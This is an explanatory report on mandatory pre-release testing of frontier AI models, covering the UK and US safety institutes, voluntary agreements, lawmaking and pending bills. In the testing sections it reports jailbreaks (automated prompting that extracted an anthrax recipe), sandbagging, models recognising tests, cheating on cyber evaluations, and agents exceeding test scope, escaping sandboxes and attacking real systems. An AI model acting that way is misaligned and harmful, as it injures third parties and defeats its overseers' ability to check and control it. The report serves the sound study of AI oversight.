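# Mandatory Testing of Frontier AI Models and the Timing of Government Legislation

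## Frontier models, safety institutes and the forms a rule can take

Mandatory testing of frontier AI models is a legal duty on AI developers to submit their most capable models to official testing before release. The duty may come with a release block, a legal power to delay, restrict or forbid the release. In early December 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had a national law imposing this duty. Government testers in both countries examine new models that the leading developers share under voluntary agreements, and a developer that stopped sharing would face no legal penalty. Britain's government promised legislation in 2024 but had still not passed any. How much a law would add depends on what a test before release can detect, how laws are made and who can cancel them.

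### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text and computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced of the day. Because this definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category without changing. Legislators want a more fixed definition, and some existing rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it in advance, but it has become a worse guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also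 improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer. A threshold on training compute does not count that additional computation.

Developers train a frontier model rather than programming its abilities directly. They set an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until it does well. Skills such as chemistry or hacking can emerge as by-products, and developers cannot always predict which ones. A clear example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to attack computers. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new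 benchmark for AI capability*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Its testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so and given access.

Pre-deployment testing examines a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before customers or the public can use it. The basic case for it is that someone has to run a model to learn about these things. But test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way it might fail.

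### Open weights and internal use

A rule that applies before release assumes that the danger starts at release and that the developer can still correct a mistake afterwards. Both assumptions hold reasonably well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers and that customers reach over the internet. If a serious problem turns up later, the company can patch the model, withdraw it or cut off a user.

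An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and its release is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find or keep another. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A test after release therefore comes too late to prevent much, and a test before release has to cover what the model could do after someone has altered it, as well as what it does as published. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability found in a closed model will probably be available for download within about a year, quite possibly from a developer in another country.

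Internal deployment strains the other assumption. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system can therefore produce value without having any outside users. Companies often run such systems with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let the systems read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used inside AI companies before anywhere else.

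Mythos Preview fits that prediction. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, and an Anthropic risk report described heavy internal use for coding and data generation while only certain customers had access. A rule triggered by general release would not have covered any of this. It also would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that accessed external systems during internal tests, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August.

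Internal use is hard to write into the rule because a company may adjust an internal system continuously, leaving no obvious date on which to require the test. A regulator also has to know that a system exists before it can ask to see it. Kwon and Casper trace the difficulty to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that duties start when a product reaches the market.

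### Safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Both names are abbreviated as AISI. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The United States set up its own institute within the Commerce Department, and that institute's successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

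The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave reasons for the state to test frontier models itself. The companies that built these models did most of the testing, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some national security tests also require secret knowledge that only a government has.

AISI is, in the words of its founding paper, "not a regulator". A regulator has legal powers over the companies it supervises. Kwon and Casper draw comparisons with the US Food and Drug Administration, to which drug companies must submit trial protocols and results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. AISI tests systems and reports its findings, and developers decide how to respond. It does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

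AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and changing this would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They support the institute and call it highly effective, but they worry that its access rests on goodwill.

### The Bletchley and Seoul promises

That goodwill became a public commitment at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's best-known product was the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on managing AI risk signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China (Hughes, 2023, *UK AI Safety Summit*). A smaller meeting on the second day produced a document that matters more for testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries, not including China, the European Union, and ten companies, including Anthropic,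 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society.

The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from companies alone judging whether their models were safe. But the statement set no penalties and no timetable for handing over models. It also gave each government a role in ensuring that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries". Most leading developers are American, so that wording gives the US government the main responsibility, although the statement also allowed other countries to protect their own citizens when companies deploy the models there.

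Early compliance was poor. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had yet to give AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more detailed promise, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Sixteen organisations, including the main American developers and China's Zhipu.ai, committed to publishing safety frameworks before the following summit in France. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable. An organisation that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. By 7 February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the list.

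This goes further than Bletchley on paper because it includes the possibility of not releasing a model, but the company picks the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. The language on outside testing is weaker still. Risk assessments "should consider" the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by home governments. Many companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve and found that discretionary wording limited what a regulator could verify. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

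### Who can undo a rule

A government that wants something firmer than a promise can choose from a few legal forms, some of which are much easier for a later government to undo than others.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | A developer and a government body | Either side | At once, or after any agreed notice |
| Executive order (United States) | The president | The president or a successor; Congress by statute; a court, if the order is unlawful | A president can revoke it in a day |
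| Statute | Parliament, or Congress and the president | The legislature, by passing another statute; in the United States also a court, if the statute is unconstitutional | Usually months or years |
| Regulation under a statute | A minister or agency, within powers that the statute grants | The minister or agency; the legislature; a court, if the regulation exceeds those powers | Often weeks or months in Britain, a year or more in the United States |

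An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where the president already has the legal power to do so. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make developers report safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Britain has no close equivalent. English judges ruled in the Case of Proclamations (1610) that the king could not create new offences by decree, and a minister who wants to force a company to hand over a model still needs an Act of Parliament.

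The Act could impose a duty to submit frontier models for testing and leave ministers to define "frontier" and choose the tests by regulation. This is attractive because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, models improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. A compute threshold written into a statute may be out of date before it takes effect. A minister can correct a threshold set by regulation fairly quickly, but can also loosen it quickly or never set one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a halfway option, in which senior ministers receive interim powers and Parliament leaves any new regulator to a separate bill.

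### From manifesto to commencement

A British law often starts in a manifesto, the programme a party publishes before a general election. A manifesto has no legal force, but by convention the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. After the election, and then usually about once a year, the monarch reads out the King's Speech. The government writes the speech, which lists the bills it intends to introduce in the coming session of Parliament. Ministers can still drop a listed bill or introduce others.

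Ministers can consult on proposals, by publishing them and inviting replies, before or after the speech. A consultation often lasts around 12 weeks, though ministers may take far longer to respond, and they are generally free to reject the views they receive.

A bill, the text that Parliament debates, usually appears only after these steps. The House of Commons and the House of Lords each consider its principle, go through it in detail and vote, and they must normally agree on the same wording. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends lapses unless Parliament carries it over, and any unfinished bill lapses at a general election. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns the bill into an Act. Commencement, when the Act's provisions take effect, may come much later, often on a date that a minister chooses. It may also never come, as with the 1928 Act to fix the date of Easter,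 which no government has commenced.

The Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other internet services, shows how long a contested technology law can take. The government published its proposals in April 2019, introduced the bill in March 2022 and obtained Royal Assent in October 2023. The duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025, almost six years after the proposals. Parliament can move much faster if ministers want it to. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed an Act to keep the Scunthorpe steelworks running. Procedure therefore explains only part of any delay, and the rest comes from ministers' priorities and how much they have decided before they start.

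In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills die in committee. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the statute calls for detailed regulations, an agency normally has to publish a draft and take public comments before issuing them. States pass their own laws through a similar process, with a governor in place of the president. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption.

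A bill that has been introduced is not yet law, though news reports sometimes confuse introducing a bill with signing one. According to Kwon and Casper's chronology, California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, on 29 September 2025. On the same day, a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced in Congress. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by the first days of January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

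## How governments test models before release today

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, is a useful example of voluntary testing because AISI published its results and then tested a newer version a month later. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from the institute's offices reprinted in The Star. Anthropic's staff and selected customers were already using the model by then, so the test was pre-release only in that the public did not yet have it.

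### The agreement and the access

The terms of the voluntary agreements differ by company. The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 that expanded an existing partnership. In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by AISI, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. CAISI, the American centre, also works with both companies but has less money. The Star reports about $10 million in 2026 funding for CAISI and £360 million in government backing for AISI.

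The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test every system, so in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the general abilities of the best existing ones. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

The developer then gives the government a version of the model, often a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. Training may continue afterwards, so the model customers use can differ from the one the government examined.

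What testers can learn depends on their access to the model. With ordinary access, they get the same refusals as any customer. That is enough to test the safeguards, but measuring what the model could do without them requires a version that does not refuse. AISI tested Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also connected the model to the internet, because a real attacker would have a connection.

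The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. Without this information, they cannot easily tell whether a model's training data included questions like theirs, or whether training taught the model to recognise a test.

No law sets a minimum period for pre-release testing, so its length depends largely on the developer's launch plans. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, says it had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025. Evaluators can run many automated tests in that time, but a proper laboratory study of whether novices with a chatbot do better at biology than novices without one can take months.

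### What the testers try

Cyber tests come in two main formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. A computer can check the answer, so testers can run the same challenge many times. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. AISI has two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human professionals roughly 20 hours, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

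Chemistry and biology are harder to test realistically, because testers don't want the model to complete a dangerous task. One quick method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. The AI Security Institute now also tests practical computer work. In October 2026 it reported on whether coding agents, models that write and run programs by themselves, could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. The same month it examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training by a user.

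In safeguard testing, a group called a red team simulates attacks on a model to find jailbreaks, which are ways around its safety rules. The Star describes four experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually supplied a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the time a break-in takes is more informative than whether one is possible. According to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works generally, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The following spring, the team needed about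 six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, The Star reports. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual misuser, but not a state or a serious criminal group. Attackers' methods are also improving. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Tests for loss of control assess whether a model could act against the people running it, and whether it would. AISI has built one set of tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself without human help and another to measure whether it can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run it. AISI also places models in simulated jobs and watches what they do. In November 2025 it reported on such tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and it has since examined whether models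 would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of a simulated network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement on multi-step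 attacks and continued improvement on the shorter challenges.

*AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got similar results a few weeks later on a suite of 95 tasks. In just over 10 minutes, it finished a reverse-engineering challenge (working out how a program functions without its source code) that had taken human experts hours. In mid-May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

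| Model, and when results appeared | Expert-level challenges solved | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5, about 1 May 2026 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

These numbers do not support a ranking of the first two models. The GPT-5.5 summary ranks GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview on expert challenges, even though its 71.4% is lower than Mythos Preview's 73%, so the two percentages probably come from different task sets or settings. The range results come from too few attempts to help. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a score of 3 out of 10, and about 3% to 56% for a score of 2 out of 10.

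The tests show that both models can carry out the attack from start to finish, and a single success would have been enough to show this. They show less about real networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no security monitoring. AISI limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, a point Quinn emphasised in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

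Outside reviewers could not settle the practical question either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 compilation of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear gain in the ability to find them. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. That is a fair argument against the most alarming reading of the scores, but a few weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence when serious attackers were still learning to use the model.

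### What the developer does with the findings

Testers send their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's September 2025 post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* gives an unusually specific example. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer systems it was using about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

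Voluntary testing handles this kind of problem well because the flaw is specific and cheap to fix, and the company wants it fixed as much as the government does. A finding that a model is too capable is different, because the remedy may be to delay or restrict a product that was very expensive to build. The developer makes that decision, and the public may never hear what the testers advised, since AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

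Publication also tends to follow the company's timetable. Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), its account of the model's abilities and safety tests, on the day of the announcement. For six days the company's description of a model it considered too dangerous to release was the main one available.

### What a failed attempt proves

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it. Testers can miss an ability by chance alone. Suppose a model would succeed at some attack one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, it will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

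A model's score also depends partly on the testers' budget, because extra computing time improves its answers and testers have to set a limit. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in the summer of 2026 that raising the usual limits changed measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to move. Earlier work with the security company Irregular had suggested the same. A well-funded intelligence service could spend more on one target than AISI spends on a whole evaluation.

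The May result for Cooling Tower came from a newer checkpoint, so the April version may have lacked the ability, in which case AISI's earlier test did not miss it. The result does show how soon a negative finding can become outdated. A government that had cleared Mythos Preview in April because the model could not attack industrial systems would have needed to revisit the decision within about five weeks.

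Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers have to read the records of what it did as well as count the flags it reached.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute ran a game to compare ten methods of detecting it. If sandbagging became common and hard to detect, testers could rely much less on low scores on dangerous tasks, though they could still rely on high scores because a model cannot fake a working attack on a network.

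### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of tests of conduct is that they assume a model behaves in the test as it would in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

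A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own tests. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge model scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, the level at which the awareness connects to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) reports these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

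The complaint is a good one, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested could skew the results in either direction. The model might behave better, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also behave worse, because it mistakes a real system for a harmless simulation. Testers would need to compare its behavior with and without the suspicion to know which effect is larger.

Making the tests more convincing would help, but is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

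Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, which often reveals its plans. Developers rely on the same text to monitor models after release, typically by using another model. AISI's pre-deployment testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### The Mythos 5 incident

AISI tested Mythos 5 with an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and later investigated why the model had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

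The test was meant to measure skill, and it revealed a problem of conduct that a shorter or more restricted test might well have missed. But the internet connection that made the test realistic also made it dangerous, so AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of the runs, and a review of its test design. By about 1 October, it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). If a law had barred developers from releasing models until the official test was complete, a pause like this could have delayed every developer waiting to be tested.

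### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November 2026 the British government published a letter from AISI's directors about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They called themselves "highly uncertain", but thought that if development continued as it was, models might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control them.

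Part of the case rests on the cyber tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates each task by its length and tracks how quickly the length that models can manage is growing. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the letter's figures, which put the doubling time at eight months on an earlier estimate, under five months by February 2026, and even less for the strongest models since then. AISI had earlier given the February estimate as 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact and describes the cyber tasks behind the trend as a narrow set, so other capabilities may not be improving at the same pace.

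The warning about safety techniques would apply even if testing were perfect. A test could show that a model is dangerous when no one has a reliable way to make it safe, and the only choice left would be whether to release it. Burnham's response left that choice to the companies. He asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The same announcement mentioned another £500 million from the Budget for several purposes, including frontier AI testing and cyber defence.

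AISI has not asked for powers to compel developers either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, it wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, while developers were still building their models, but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### Refusals and resident assessors

None of these methods works unless the developer gives access to the model. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. A few months later, shortly before the general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for this testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the Bletchley agreement, and to publish the developer's justification.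 Naming a developer is a mild sanction, but it was about the strongest one available without a new law.

Access improved after that, and AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year, but access was still voluntary. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee again listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap.

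Meanwhile, the companies have given some private assessors much greater access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

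An assessor inside a company can examine models that the company has not released and may never release, and can compare the company's public statements with its internal records. In METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A government tester who received a finished model a few weeks before launch would have had little chance of learning that.

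The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. A bank cannot choose its examiners or limit what they look at, and their regulator can order it to change. METR has no such power, and it lacks the secret intelligence that AISI can use when testing for national security risks. It also needs the company's permission to show its evidence. In November 2026, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

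## What the mandatory testing proposals would require

A law could give AISI and METR a right to the access they now receive by permission. The British and American proposals differ on which models to cover, who should examine them, what the examiners may see and whether a bad result would stop a release. Some rely more on published information and private audits than on government tests.

### The British proposals

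The fullest British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee's MPs scrutinise a government department, and ministers can reject their recommendations. The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for frontier AI. They want definitions of acceptable harm and risk, statutory powers of access to models, and independent verification of companies' safety claims. They also want controls on training, containment and internal use, and evidence of safety before release. Developers would have to report incidents. The state could restrict or halt deployment, and irreversible releases would need stronger safeguards. The last two gaps are liability and redress for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

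A power of access would close only one of the ten. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Compulsory testing would not guarantee it either, unless the law gave the final decision to someone other than the developer. The MPs think a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. They also doubt that any one measure is enough, and suggest combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

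Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, has suggested a simpler rule that would bar sales of untested models. Her interest followed an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

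Proposals for mandatory testing predate these incidents, and not all their supporters expected a catastrophe. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models even though it called fears of threats to human existence exaggerated. The committee was more worried about cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, but it did not rule out dangerous capabilities spreading uncontrollably.

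On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, also asked developers in America and China to open their models to independent testers before release, because "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). MI6 is tracking whether AI could speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or help people attack infrastructure and the cryptography the economy depends on.

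Metreweli made a request at the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar, but did not propose a statute. Her request extended to Chinese companies that a British statute would struggle to reach. She also called for crisis hotlines with China. She described the value of quiet channels to adversaries, who she said were often just as concerned about the changes in the world (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*).

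### The American bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it deployed it anyway.

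The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on disclosure and on private assessors that the government would license. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since proposed a revised version. The duty to publish a safety framework is the least disputed part of such bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies it as the core of an emerging consensus that already includes state laws and bills from California to Massachusetts.

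Two other federal proposals go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

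| Kind of power | Proposal | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish a safety framework; critical safety incidents go to the government |
| Duty to disclose | Commons committee | Developers report incidents and supply safety evidence before release |
| Duty to be tested | Commons committee | The law compels access to models |
| Duty to be tested | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers take part in Energy Department testing |
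| Duty to be tested | FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers' safety practices |
| Duty to be tested | SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| Release block | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No deployment by a developer that refuses to take part |
| Release block | Onwurah | No sale of an untested model |
| Release block | MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval |
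| Release block | Commons committee | Power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Release block | Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act | Power to block dangerous models |

### Which models the law would cover

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act both use training compute to determine which models they cover. A developer can estimate training compute with the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

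Take an imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

This is above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but below 10^26, the threshold in both American bills. The Act's rules for the most capable models would therefore presumptively apply to the model, while the American bills would not cover it.

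The developer's design and training choices could change which thresholds the model meets. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Another 2.8 × 10^25 operations, 39% of the original amount, would bring the imaginary model up to the American threshold. Many large models also use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should then count only those. If the imaginary model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would be about 7.2 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size could easily misjudge whether it meets either threshold.

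The FRONTIER Act adds two tests of the developer's size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These tests exclude universities and small firms. But because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars from investors and not yet sold anything would not count as large, and so would not have to publish a safety framework, however capable its model was.

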